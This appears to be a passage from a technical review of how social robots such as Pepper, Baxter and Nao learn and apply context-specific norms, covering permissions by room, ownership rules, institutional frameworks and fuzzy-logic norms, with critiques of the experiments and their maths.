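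Ayub and Wagner also conclude that the results "clearly show" that their approach limits catastrophic forgetting. This is open to doubt because the test used only five room categories. In their own 2023 paper, they criticise robot studies that teach ten or fewer object classes, because forgetting appears when a system learns many classes over many rounds. Image benchmarks provide better evidence. In *Continual Learning of Visual Concepts for Robots through Limited Supervision*, Ayub and Wagner (2021) report that an earlier version of the method reached 69.9% accuracy on 100 classes of images learned ten at a time, compared with 64.8% for the best of three competitors. Even such benchmarks may overstate how well a method works. Later work from Ayub's laboratory, summarised on Mila's *Ali Ayub* page (Mila is an AI institute in Quebec), found that success on short tests with uniform data does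 not necessarily predict how a system behaves when the data change or learning continues for much longer.

### What Pepper learned about permissions

Pepper started with six actions it could perform on command: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. It talks loudly by running its speech module at a higher volume, and it watches by capturing and processing images. The action in each norm is therefore grounded from the start, which is an advantage over the 2017 work, where actions such as "reading" were just words on a questionnaire.

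Once the experimenter had typed the room's name, Pepper picked actions at random and asked whether each was permissible. The researchers set the limit of three questions arbitrarily, on the assumption that people would find more of them annoying. After ten locations, Pepper held these intervals for its permissions:

| Action | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
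| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| Listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | not asked | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Watch | [0, 0] | not asked | [1, 1] | not asked | [1, 1] |
| Walk | [1, 1] | not asked | not asked | [1, 1] | not asked |

Each entry rests on little evidence. With two rooms per category and three questions per room, Pepper could collect at most six answers per column. An interval such as [0, 0.5] reflects a disagreement, so it needs two answers. In every column, the answers add up to six only if each [0, 0] and each [1, 1] rests on a single reply. This means that each of the 18 fully certain norms comes from one answer by one person. It also means that the experimenter gave the opposite answer all six times Pepper repeated a question in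 the second room of a category.

The norms may have differed between the two rooms. In that case "library" is too coarse a context, and the robot should have stored permissions for each library separately. The answers may also have been artificial. The experimenter based them on the 2017 studies, in which people disagreed about some actions and the scenes included no classroom, office or kitchen. If the disagreement reflects divided opinion, the robot needs more answers per category rather than finer categories. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because none of the answers came from people who used these rooms.

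Asking at random also left gaps. Six questions in each category would have been enough to cover all six actions, but Pepper covered them all only in the bathrooms. Elsewhere, it repeated some questions and never learned, for example, whether it may walk around in a library. The repeats were still useful because they exposed the disagreements. A robot that plans to act on its norms would have to balance covering every action with repeating questions to find disagreements, which random choice does not do.

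Pepper's format can represent obligations and prohibitions, but the experiment covered only permissions. This limitation matters most in the library, where answering "yes" when Pepper asks if it may be quiet permits silence without requiring it. Pepper therefore could not have learned that it must be quiet there, which is the norm most people would name first.

The bathroom entry for watching raises a different problem. The experimenter told Pepper that it may not capture images in a bathroom, but Pepper recognises rooms by filming them, so it had already filmed this one. A robot that works this way will break the norm on every visit unless it can identify the bathroom by other means, such as a map or a sign on the door.

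### How a "no" and a "yes" combine

Under Sarathy and colleagues' 2017 rule, a norm's interval starts at [0, 1] and narrows only a little with each answer, whereas Pepper sets the interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1] after a single reply.

This becomes a problem when the next reply disagrees. Ayub and Wagner describe what happened with talking quietly. In the first library the experimenter said it was not permissible, so Pepper stored [0, 0]. In the second the experimenter said it was, and Pepper changed the interval to [0, 0.5]. The researchers say they use the 2017 model, but its update rule gives a different result. With equal weights for old and new evidence, the calculation is:

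Bel_new = 0.5·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5

Pl_new = 0.5·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5

The interval should then be [0.5, 0.5]. Other weights would move this point but could not produce [0, 0.5], because [0, 0] has no width and a complete answer cannot widen an interval under the 2017 rule.

A result of [0.5, 0.5] means that the evidence is complete and evenly split. [0, 0.5] means that nothing supports the permission, half of the evidence counts against it and the other half is missing. In the second case, the experimenter's "yes" has weakened the case against quiet talking without adding any support for it. Under the 2017 rule with equal weights, [0, 0.5] would be correct for a robot that began in ignorance and heard a single "no", or for one that held [0, 0] and got no reply to its second question.

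In Pepper's version, the result also depends on the order of the visits. Pepper got one "yes" and one "no" about talking quietly in kitchens, and the same in libraries, yet the centres of the intervals are 0.75 and 0.25. The kitchen interval is [0.5, 1], presumably because the "yes" came first there. A robot that allowed itself every action with a centre above 0.5 would talk quietly in kitchens but not in libraries, and would do the reverse if it had visited the rooms in a different order. By the same logic, the interval of [0.5, 1] for being quiet in the library implies that the experimenter told Pepper in the second library that it was not allowed to be quiet. It is hard to imagine a real library with that norm, which makes it somewhat more likely that the disagreements were artificial.

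The interval widths are also misleading. Norms that Pepper checked twice have wide intervals, while norms that rest on a single reply have intervals of zero width, so they look certain. A robot that asked for help wherever its intervals were wide would keep asking about the norms it had checked most and never question the others. Starting from [0, 1] would fix this. With the weights 0.9 and 0.1, a "no" followed by a "yes" would then give [0.1, 0.91], an appropriately wide interval for two contradictory answers.

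### From learned norms to behaviour

In this experiment, a person drove Pepper from room to room, and the experimenter typed the room labels and the answers on a keyboard. Pepper recorded the video, predicted the category and spoke its predictions aloud. The experimenter always gave the correct label before Pepper asked about norms, so Pepper's mistakes about rooms could not affect what it learned about permissions. At the reported error rate, a robot that relied on its own predictions would file the answers from about one room in five under the wrong category or an unnecessary new one. This kind of confusion distorted the unreliable agent's norms in the 2017 simulation.

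Pepper never acted on a norm. Ayub and Wagner give the example of a robot that recognises a library and lowers its voice, but they left the component that would choose such an action for future work. Their 2021 overview describes the Pepper study as the first to examine online learning of norms for social robots, but then proposes a robot that learns about objects instead, spending a month asking a human teacher about 240 objects it is curious about. Ayub now describes his goal as the long-term personalization of autonomous robots, and he does not mention norms in his summary of that research.

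His later work did connect learned contexts to physical action, though the purpose was to fetch objects. In *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots*, Ayub, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2024) used a Fetch robot, which has wheels and an arm. They taught it 20 household objects and two contexts, a kitchen and a home office, which it recognised by the objects in them. When someone typed the name of an object, the robot predicted which context the object belonged to, drove there, picked up the object and brought it back.

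The researchers repeated a course of 16 teaching rounds five times over two months. The share of successful fetches fell from 80% after the first round to 56% after the tenth, mainly because the robot confused more objects as it learned more. It still predicted the right context 93% to 100% of the time, but this task was easier than Pepper's because there were only two contexts and no object appeared in both. The robot's old memories also faded, which helped when the researchers moved objects. Without fading, a fetch took about 130 seconds instead of 97, because the robot first looked in places where the object used to be. A norm learner could use a similar mechanism when house rules change, but Ayub and colleagues did not try this. The researchers acted as the users themselves, in a mock home in a laboratory.

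It is unclear whether ordinary people would put up with so much teaching. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) examined how people perceive a robot that they teach over several sessions. Participants did not consider such robots very trustworthy or competent, regardless of the robot's learning method or how many sessions they had completed.

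Other researchers have come closer to turning an answer into an action. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) translates users' remarks into a condition and one of several responses, including doing the task now, doing it later, reminding the user and doing nothing. One user wants the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only to remind them at weekends, and another never wants it to operate the stove. This format specifies what a robot should do in a given context, which Pepper's table does not. However, it records the wishes of individual users, which may not be norms that a community shares.

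Work from 2025 and 2026 on home robots that keep learning has mostly been about goals and objects. In *COOPERA* (2025), a robot infers a simulated person's goal, helps with it, and improves from feedback at the end of each of five days. *EgoAsk* (2026) addresses teaching household robots about their users' personal objects. *Mind the Context* is closer to Pepper's problem because it concerns robots that keep learning which actions are socially appropriate as their surroundings change, but its method scores actions instead of storing explicit permissions.

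Acting on context-specific norms, the step that Pepper lacked, has advanced furthest in simulation. In one part of *LUDIUS*, a language model has to control a robot according to the explicit household rules of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year. Six recent proprietary models passed between 77% and 87% of the 100 episodes, while the older GPT-4o passed 37%. However, the simulator gave the models the name of the room and the rules, both of which Pepper had to learn.

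## A Baxter robot that learns who owns what and which objects to leave alone

Pepper learned what it was allowed to do in each room but never acted on it. A year earlier, *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) had presented a system that acts on the norms it learns. The system controls Baxter, a two-armed robot that works at a table, and refuses to pick up or throw away an object if a norm forbids it. The context here is ownership, a relation between people and objects that is usually invisible to a camera.

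Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who stops a cleaning robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn three things from this: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot should not pick it up, and the reason is that it is Casey's. The system stores these as an ownership relation, a permission for one object and a general rule.

### Owners, permissions and rules

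For each object, the system stores the probability that each known person owns it. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together. If two people claim the same object, the system records them as joint owners.

A permission specifies whether the robot may perform a particular action on a particular object. The system learns rules from these examples, and permissions can also record exceptions. For example, a robot might be allowed to handle all of Blake's things except his favourite pencil.

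A rule forbids an action under certain conditions, for example:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

Here "any" means any person the system knows. Conditions can also refer to properties that sensors can check, such as an object's colour or the area it is in. The system has no rules that require an action, and it allows everything not explicitly forbidden, so a robot that has learned no rules will throw away whatever it is told to.

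When it is uncertain who owns an object, it is also uncertain whether an action on it is forbidden. If Alexis is the only person the system knows and there is a 75% chance that a wallet is hers, the rule above has a value of 0.75 for that wallet. The robot obeys the rule if this value is above a threshold that the user sets. A single threshold for all actions would be a poor choice, since throwing a wallet away is much harder to undo than picking it up.

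### From a reprimand to a rule

Suppose there are three cups on a table. Ana owns cup A, and nobody owns B or C. A and B are blue, and C is red. The robot knows all this but has no rules yet. People have already let it take B and C, but when it reaches for A, Ana says "don't take that".

The program starts with a rule that forbids picking up anything. It then adds conditions and keeps the most promising versions, as long as they still cover cup A. It scores each version by its false positive value, which measures how far the rule forbids things that people have allowed:

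| Candidate rule | Wrongly forbids | False positive value |
|---|---|---|
| forbid pickUp | B and C | 2 |
| forbid pickUp if isColored blue | B | 1 |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy any | nothing | 0 |
| forbid pickUp if ownedBy Ana | nothing | 0 |

The program adopts a rule only if its score is low enough. When the robot is unsure who owns an object, the scores can be fractions. For instance, if there were a 30% chance that cup B was Ana's, the last two rules would each score 0.3. Because these rules tie, one reprimand isn't enough to choose between them. The robot needs an example with someone else's cup to learn whether the norm applies to everyone's cups or only Ana's.

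If people later allow something that a rule forbids, the program makes an exception. It looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the newly allowed object and as few forbidden ones as possible, then subtracts that version from the original rule. For example, once Ben has let the robot take one of his cups, a robot with the rule about all owners could exclude Ben's cups from it.

People can also state a rule directly, and the program may then narrow it to fit earlier examples. Tan and colleagues reason that "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means "don't touch anyone's stuff".

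### From a reprimand to an owner

A robot that already knows the rule can learn something different from the same reprimand. Suppose it has learned "forbid pickUp if ownedBy any" but isn't sure who owns cup A, and gives Ana a probability of 0.5 and Ben 0.2. Such first estimates come from a classifier that compares the object with things people have already claimed, using its position, its colour and when each person last handled it.

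When someone forbids the robot to take the cup, the system updates each person's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(owner | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owner) · P(owner) / P(forbidden)

If Ana owned the cup, the rule would certainly forbid taking it, so the first term is 1, and the same holds for Ben. The denominator is the probability that at least one of them owns it. If the two estimates are independent, this is 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6. The new probabilities are:

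Ana: 1 · 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83

Ben: 1 · 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

The update depends heavily on which other rules the robot has. If it also had a rule against taking blue cups, that rule would fully explain the reprimand, and the probabilities would stay at 0.5 and 0.2. If it instead had no other rules and knew of no one but Ana, the probability that the cup was hers would rise to 1 from any value above zero. The robot would then be certain that Ana owned the cup even if the speaker had only meant that the coffee in it was hot.

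The update changes nothing for cups B and C. The researchers keep inferred owners out of the classifier's training data so that the system does not treat its own guesses as new evidence. They do include explicit claims such as "that's mine", which can therefore change the estimates for similar objects nearby.

The system also has to decide whether to respond to a surprising reprimand by adding a rule or by revising its estimate of who owns the object. Ideally it would infer rules and owners together, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to all possible rules, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and updates its estimates of who owns what.

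This cut-off makes an experienced robot slow to learn new norms. If the 10% refers to all permissions so far, a single conflicting reprimand makes the robot search for rules only if it has received fewer than ten permissions in total. After 100 permissions that fit its rules, it would need 12 conflicting ones before it searched again. Until then, it would explain each violation of an unfamiliar norm by revising its beliefs about who owns what.

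### Tests with simulated blocks

The simulated experiments used 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away anything that has an owner, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. All results are averages over 100 trials.

In the first experiment, the system received permissions for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. (One passage in the paper gives three quarters instead of half.) The table shows accuracy followed by the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly. The F1 score combines the share of predicted prohibitions that were real with the share of real prohibitions that the rules predicted.

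| Knowledge of owners | All blocks | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.787 / 0.523 |
| 40% to 80% certain | 0.889 / 0.840 | 0.842 / 0.724 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 |

When ownership was certain and at least half of the permissions were given, the learned rules generally meant the same as the real ones. With less or noisier information, they often differed considerably, even though they still predicted most permissions correctly. This weakens one argument for explicit norms, which is that people can inspect them, because someone who reads a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples will expect the wrong behaviour in other cases.

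In the second experiment, the system received the true owners and permissions for half of the blocks, then predicted the owners of the rest. Accuracy was 0.904 without the Bayesian update and 0.897 with it. The update could hardly have helped, because every block with a known permission also had a known owner.

The more informative test is to give the system reprimands without naming the owners. Tan and colleagues report that it inferred the correct owners, but they omit the figures because, they say, the result follows from a correct implementation of Bayes' rule. It follows only if the system's rules are right. A robot that has learned its rules from a few examples will have some wrong ones, and the paper doesn't report how well it would infer owners from those.

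The setup also made owners easy to predict. Each person's blocks lay close together, and people handled their own blocks about once every 10 seconds and other people's about once every 1,000 seconds. The system can represent shared ownership, but the experiments did not test it because no block had two owners.

In the third experiment, the system had to collect or throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per run in both tasks. A system that assumed everything was allowed would make 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so learning clearly helped. But a robot that always refused to throw blocks away would make only five mistakes in that task, one for each block without an owner. It would be useless for clearing a table. The experiment gives leaving rubbish behind the same weight as throwing out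 someone's belongings, although most people would mind the second more.

In the collecting task, the final rules were 97.5% accurate, but ownership accuracy was only 34.4%. The system had been told only which blocks belonged to the second person, because no other owner mattered for this task. A robot can therefore follow its current norms well while being wrong about who owns most objects, and these errors will cause trouble only when it learns a norm that depends on who owns them.

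### Three scenes with the physical robot

Tan and colleagues demonstrate the physical robot in a three-scene video but report no success rates for it. In the first scene, Baxter is clearing the table when a user, Xuan, stops it from throwing away a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter takes this as a claim, a permission and a rule. It then correctly predicts that the other red objects are Xuan's too and leaves them alone.

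In the second scene, another user, Jake, tells Baxter to throw away one of Xuan's objects. Baxter refuses and apologises. Jake then claims to be the sole owner, and Baxter throws the object away. In the third scene, Baxter knows the owners from the start. Users forbid it to pick up three owned objects and allow it to pick up one unowned object. From this it learns not to pick up anything that has an owner, and it refuses the next request to do so.

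Perception was much simpler than it would be in a home. Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff* describes the objects as blocks on a table. According to the documentation of *OwnageBot*, the Yale Social Robotics Lab software behind the system, Baxter tracked objects by ArUco tags, printed square markers that a camera can easily identify and locate. The tracker supplied each object's identity, position and colour, so Baxter didn't have to recognise a cup or tell two similar cups apart. Speech recognition turned spoken words into text, but the documentation mentions no face or voice recognition. Users identify themselves with the command "i am" followed by a name. In simulation, the tracker made no errors.

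The system therefore depends on honest users. Anyone could type another person's name, and even a correctly identified user can take over an object by claiming it, as Jake did. The users in the video were apparently two of the researchers, who had no reason to mislead the robot. In a family, a child might claim a sibling's toy, and the robot would need a way to weigh the two claims. Disagreements between residents are still difficult for much newer systems. In *LUDIUS*, the frontier models succeeded least often in episodes about requests that affect several people.

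Tan and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The norms cover only the robot's own actions, so Baxter can't judge whether Jake may take Xuan's block. The system can't resolve conflicts between norms, and it has only a small, fixed set of actions and conditions. It also has no norms that refer to time, which borrowing requires. Their paper opens with the example of a tool that a colleague has shared temporarily, but this system could at best store that permission as an exception for one object.

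### Later work on finding owners

Recent research has mostly improved how robots identify owners. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called COIN in a simulated home with three family members and 34 objects. A language model, GPT-4o, estimates who owns an object from people's roles in the family, who has used what, and nearby or similar objects. If the estimate remains uncertain, the robot asks.

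COIN identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of the objects after asking about 28 questions. Without questions, it identified only 57.4%, slightly less than a simple rule that assigns each object to its last user (58.8%). Its high accuracy therefore depended on asking about most of the objects. ActOwL, an earlier system that Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues describe in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, asked about 20 questions in the same test and reached 67.4%.

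Hashimoto and colleagues say the last-user rule is in the style of Tan's system, but it uses only one of that system's three clues and can name only one owner. The rule was right about every object that only its owner used, but about only 11% of those that several people shared, a case the 2019 simulated blocks left out.

A physical robot can now also learn who owns what without using tags or asking questions. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, used Spot, a four-legged robot, in an office. Spot recognises people by face and body, tracks individual objects, and records who uses what. It treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it. In four tasks that depended on ownership, Spot was asked to go to a particular person's ball or backpack, and it succeeded in 37 of 40 runs.

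The method depends on recognising people reliably. On three hours of sitcom footage, it answered 84% of questions about owners correctly, but only 50% when the researchers swapped half of the identities. The robot must also continuously record what people do with their things, and Huber and colleagues recommend consent procedures and limits on how long the data are kept.

COIN and COOL both use ownership to interpret requests such as "bring me my cup", but neither learns what a robot may do with the cup once the robot knows who owns it. Spot could find a particular person's mug in a real office but had no rule against taking it to someone else. Baxter had such rules, but it needed a tag on every object.

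## Abstract rules tied to particular places: institutions and fuzzy rules

Baxter's rules named things that one robot could do and track, such as pickUp, trash and ownedBy, so someone would have to rewrite them for a different robot. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, avoid this by writing the norms once, in general terms such as "buyer" and "goods", and listing what these terms refer to in a particular place. But some norms contain words such as "quiet" or "adequate distance", which no list of objects can define. Other researchers have used fuzzy logic for these.

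### Institutions, domains and groundings

Tomic and colleagues take the word "institution" from economics and the social sciences. In their framework, an institution is the set of rules for one type of social situation, such as a purchase or a football match:

Institution = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

Arts are artifacts, the things that the norms mention. Some norms apply a qualifier, such as "must", "at" or "before", to one or more triples of a role, an action and an artifact. For example, "A buyer must pay" becomes must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)). Others limit how many agents can hold a role, for instance by requiring exactly one buyer.

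The concrete setting is called the domain:

Domain = ⟨A, O, B, F, R⟩

It contains agents A, objects O and behaviours B. The affordances F specify which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. The state variables R record what can change, such as an object's position or whether a robot's "give" behaviour is active.

A grounding connects the two by assigning agents to roles, behaviours to actions and objects to artifacts:

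Grounding = ⟨G_A, G_B, G_O⟩

"Grounding" here means tying "Goods" to the symbol "battery", which is narrower than tying a symbol to sensors. Another program still has to find the battery in a camera image.

A grounding is admissible if every role has the right number of agents and each agent can do what its role obliges it to do. A robot that cannot hand over money, for example, cannot be the buyer.

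*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) grounds a "Store" institution in two simulated settings. In one, a robot named Robby buys a battery, and in the other, a robot named Forky takes boxes from a conveyor belt to a disposal hatch.

| Term in the institution | Shop | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
| GetGoods | pick | lift |
| Goods | battery | box |
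| Pay | transfer money | leave the box |
| PayPlace | cash register | disposal hatch |

The norms are the same in both settings. The buyer must get the goods and no other object, must pay at the place of payment, and must get the goods before paying. A later version adds that the buyer must leave through the exit and must pay before leaving.

### Norms as conditions on recorded states

The framework defines what a norm means through trajectories. A state is the value of every state variable at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states over a period of time. The meaning of a norm is the set of all trajectories that comply with it. Two of the definitions, in slightly simplified form, are:

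must(role, act): for every agent a in the role, there is a time t at which a performs act

before(act₁, act₂): for all times t₁ and t₂, if act₁ happens at t₁ and act₂ happens at t₂, then t₁ < t₂

Suppose Robby picks up the battery at time 1, pays at the register at time 2 and leaves at time 3. This trajectory complies with every norm of the shop. If he instead walks out at time 2 without paying, the 2018 definition of "before" is still satisfied, because he makes no payment that could come too late. Detecting the theft requires a separate "must pay" norm.

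The 2019 version closes this gap by requiring both actions to happen. It also gives each norm one of three states. For example, the norm about paying before leaving is neutral while Robby is still shopping, fulfilled if he pays and then leaves, and violated if he leaves first.

These definitions are easy to get wrong. In both papers, the formula for "before" covers every pair of agents in the two roles and every pair of times. In a shop with two buyers, the first would violate the norm by leaving before the second had paid. A customer who came back for another purchase would also violate it, because the second payment comes after the first exit. The examples avoid both problems because they have one buyer who makes one purchase. The fix would be simple, but a designer could miss the error because it isn't apparent from the English sentence "pay before leaving".

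### Verification, planning and execution

Verification means checking whether a past course of events complied with an institution. The program turns each norm into a constraint on the state variables and adds the recorded values. If all the constraints can hold together, the course of events complied. To save computation, the program checks intervals during which a variable keeps the same value instead of every moment.

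Tomic and colleagues demonstrate this with two short picture stories about Nao, a small humanoid robot, and a woman named Sally. In both, Nao hands Sally cash. In the first story she gives him a battery, and in the second she gives the cash back. The second story satisfies every "must" norm, because the definition of "must" ignores which object an agent uses and Sally gives Nao something. It fails a separate "use" norm, which requires her to give him the goods. The researchers entered the stories as symbols, so this example involved no sensors or physical robot.

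A planner takes the same constraints and searches for a trajectory that satisfies them. A program called the Institution Manager then sends the planned behaviours to the robots. Temporal logic is a more standard language for such constraints.

The researchers tested planning and execution on physical robots with a children's game. A catcher chases a runner, who visits letters marked on the floor and has to say a word beginning with each letter before moving on. In the first version, a robot called an mbot chased a Turtlebot. For the second version, the researchers changed one entry in the grounding so that the mbot chased a child.

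The example shows that the same norms can apply to a robot and a person. It is weaker evidence about perception, because the mbot found the runner using radio tags in the floor and a tag reader in the child's shoe. The planner also has less control over a child than over a robot, since it can only assume that she will play her part. Tomic and colleagues report no success rates for either version.

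Choosing the right institution would be harder. The 2018 trading institution requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods, while the 2019 shop requires the reverse. Each order is normal in some kinds of shops, so a robot has to know which kind it is in. Tomic and colleagues list recognising an institution from people's behaviour as a problem their framework can express, but they do not solve it. They also leave open how institutions combine, for example when a game takes place in a school that has its own rules.

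### Learning to follow the norms of a shop

In the 2019 work, reinforcement learning replaces the planner that used to decide what the robot does. Robby tries out actions and repeats those that bring reward. The norms supply the reward, so the designer doesn't have to invent a separate scoring system for each task. All five experiments ran in a game engine, where picking up an object or paying took a single step.

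In the simplest scheme, Robby received a reward of 1 after fulfilling every norm. This worked in a shop with three items, but with 13 items only one of ten training runs succeeded. The researchers then cut Robby's input from 162 numbers, which included details of every item in view, to 39. The abstract version described only the objects named in the grounding and marked everything else as merely present. With this input, almost all runs came close to the best possible behaviour.

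The abstract input also made Robby's training reusable. When the researchers changed "Goods" from the battery to a drill, Robby bought the drill without further training. In the factory yard, Forky used Robby's training and delivered the box in most episodes, while a robot trained there from scratch had achieved almost nothing after four million steps.

In this test, Forky inherited the skill of fetching a particular object and taking it to a particular place. Nobody in the factory yard buys anything, and "paying" there means putting down a box. The test does not show that a norm can be transferred to a new place, because the researchers added the norm about paying before leaving only in the next experiment. They also suggest that the same institution could represent "Bring me a glass of water". If a duty to pay and a request for water have the same representation, the framework captures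 the order of actions but not the demand from others that makes an action a norm.

The reward scheme in the next experiment has a similar weakness. There were five norms, and Robby received 0.2 for each one he fulfilled, plus 1 for fulfilling them all. After a violation he received no further rewards. He also lost 0.0001 per step, for up to 2,000 steps. A robot that takes the battery and leaves without paying therefore ends with about 0, while one that does nothing for all 2,000 steps ends with −0.2. This does little harm as long as Robby can pay, because fulfilling every norm scores almost 2. But if the register were closed, stealing the battery would score better than leaving it on the shelf.

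### Vague words and fuzzy sets

Tomic and colleagues mention that their framework could express silence as a norm by requiring the volume of a behaviour to be "at lower levels" or off, but they do not say how low. *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies* (Wasik, Tomic and colleagues, 2018) describes norms in human language as inherently vague and abstract. This vagueness lets people apply one norm in many situations, but a robot needs a translation. In her thesis, Wasik (2020) calls this translation "norm realization" and makes it the core mechanism of her framework for groups of robots.

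*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024, *International Journal of Social Robotics*) uses the "adequate distance" between two people in conversation as its example of a vague norm. This distance depends on the situation, the culture and the individuals. The system, also called SONAR, handles such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

A membership function gives the degree to which a measurement fits a term such as "medium distance". SONAR uses trapezoidal functions. As distance increases, the degree for "medium distance" rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 over a range called the core, and falls back to 0. Neighbouring terms overlap, so a distance can be partly medium and partly high.

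A degree of 0.8 for "medium" describes how well the word fits a distance, which the robot may have measured exactly. The uncertainty interval in Sarathy and colleagues' norms instead measures evidence. A robot could be certain that it should keep a medium distance and still not know what people consider medium.

SONAR had a precedent in CARESSES, a European and Japanese project to make assistive robots culturally competent. As part of that project, Bruno and colleagues, including Pecora and Saffiotti, proposed a framework for culture-aware robots in 2017 that, like SONAR, used fuzzy logic. CARESSES also helped fund the 2018 work on institutions.

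### From a measured distance to a volume

SONAR uses one set of rules to interpret the situation and another to adjust the robot's behaviour. Two chains of these rules matter for a person who stands a little over a metre away:

IF distance is medium, THEN the situation is social; IF it is social, THEN speak at medium volume

IF distance is high, THEN the situation is public; IF it is public, THEN speak at high volume

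Suppose, for illustration, that "medium" has degree 1 between 0.8 and 1.1 metres and falls to 0 at 2.1 metres, while "high" rises from 0 to 1 between 1.1 and 2.1 metres. For a measured distance of 1.3 metres, the degrees are:

medium: (2.1 − 1.3) / (2.1 − 1.1) = 0.8

high: (1.3 − 1.1) / (2.1 − 1.1) = 0.2

The situation is therefore social to degree 0.8 and public to degree 0.2, and the rules pass these degrees on to medium and high volume. To get a single number, the robot has to combine the two. In SONAR's simulations, medium volume centres on 60 decibels and high volume on 80, so a weighted average gives:

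(0.8 · 60 + 0.2 · 80) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 64 decibels

SONAR uses Mamdani inference, which cuts off each volume's trapezoid at that volume's degree and merges the cut shapes. The usual last step is to take the centre of gravity of the merged shape. If the core and each slope of every trapezoid are 10 decibels wide, the result is 64.4 decibels, almost the same as the simple average.

Because the sets overlap, the robot's voice gets louder gradually as a person moves away. With a sharp boundary at 1.6 metres, it would jump from 60 to 80 decibels when someone took a small step back.

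SONAR also has obligations and prohibitions that are not themselves a matter of degree. One obliges the robot to greet a visible person at a social distance whom it has not yet greeted. Another forbids it from starting a topic before the greeting.

### A conversation with Nao, and two invented societies

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR in December 2022 with 25 adults at Delft University of Technology. Each person talked with a Nao robot twice, for up to ten minutes each time, once with SONAR's norms and once without them. Both versions generated replies with the same language model. The participants had five tasks. Success is the share of participants with whom the robot behaved as intended during the task, and accuracy also takes into account the times it did so at the wrong moment.

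| Task | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% | 96% |
| Playing a captain | 100% | 69% |
| Telling a secret | 72% | 68% |
| Showing interest in an object | 52% | 26% |
| Saying goodbye | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 77% | 63% |

Many errors came from perception and from crude rules. The robot was supposed to treat a participant who put on a captain's hat as its superior. It took any sight of the hat as evidence of the role, so in 11 cases it became deferential at the wrong time, for instance because it saw the hat on the table.

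The experiment hardly tested the chain from distance to volume. Participants sat facing the robot, and the researchers expected some to lean in when telling it a secret. None moved much closer, so the robot had to rely on keywords such as "secret". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fuzzy sets help a robot judge distance better than fixed thresholds would.

Participants rated the version with norms as more sociable, more enjoyable and more appropriate in its behaviour. According to the paper's abstract, perceived trust was also higher, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust. It is unclear how much the norms contributed to the better ratings, because this version asked more questions, moved more and started conversations about objects. Participants may have preferred it because it was livelier. When asked about differences, eight of them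 described the other robot as more passive.

In a separate simulation, SONAR learned what "low", "medium" and "high" meant for distance, volume and movement in two invented societies. It already had the rules, such as speaking at low volume in situations that involve duty, and it observed 1,000 interactions. After collecting 10 or 40 examples for a type of situation, it shifted and stretched its trapezoids to fit them.

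The centres of the sets soon came close to the true values, even when the robot misjudged 20% of the situations. The widths were less reliable. In the last 200 interactions, their average error was unexpectedly larger with perfect information than with misjudged situations in all four comparisons. The two societies were also very similar, with the same typical volumes and medium distances of 0.92 metres and 1 metre.

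The learning method assumes that people follow the norm. If visitors to a library ignored its rule and talked loudly, SONAR would learn to treat that volume as "low" for the library.

### What the designer supplies by hand

The two approaches solve different parts of the problem, and both still leave most of the knowledge to the designer.

| Component | Institutions | SONAR |
|---|---|---|
| The norms | Written by hand | Written by hand |
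| Which norms apply | The designer chooses the institution | Handwritten rules infer the situation from distance, words and objects |
| What the terms mean | A handwritten formula for each qualifier | Fuzzy sets, which the program can adjust from data (tested in simulation only) |
| Connection to the robot | A handwritten grounding and list of affordances | Programs that detect people and objects and control the robot |

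Institutions are easier to move to another robot because their norms don't mention particular machines or objects. SONAR's software can also run on other robots, but a rule that recognises a captain by his hat would not be useful in a hospital. However, SONAR can infer from a measurement that a conversation has become personal, whereas the institution framework needs the situation as an input. A designer could combine the two by replacing the strict definition of "at", which requires two positions to be equal, with a fuzzy one. Tomic and colleagues allow for more sophisticated spatial relations, but their examples don't include any.

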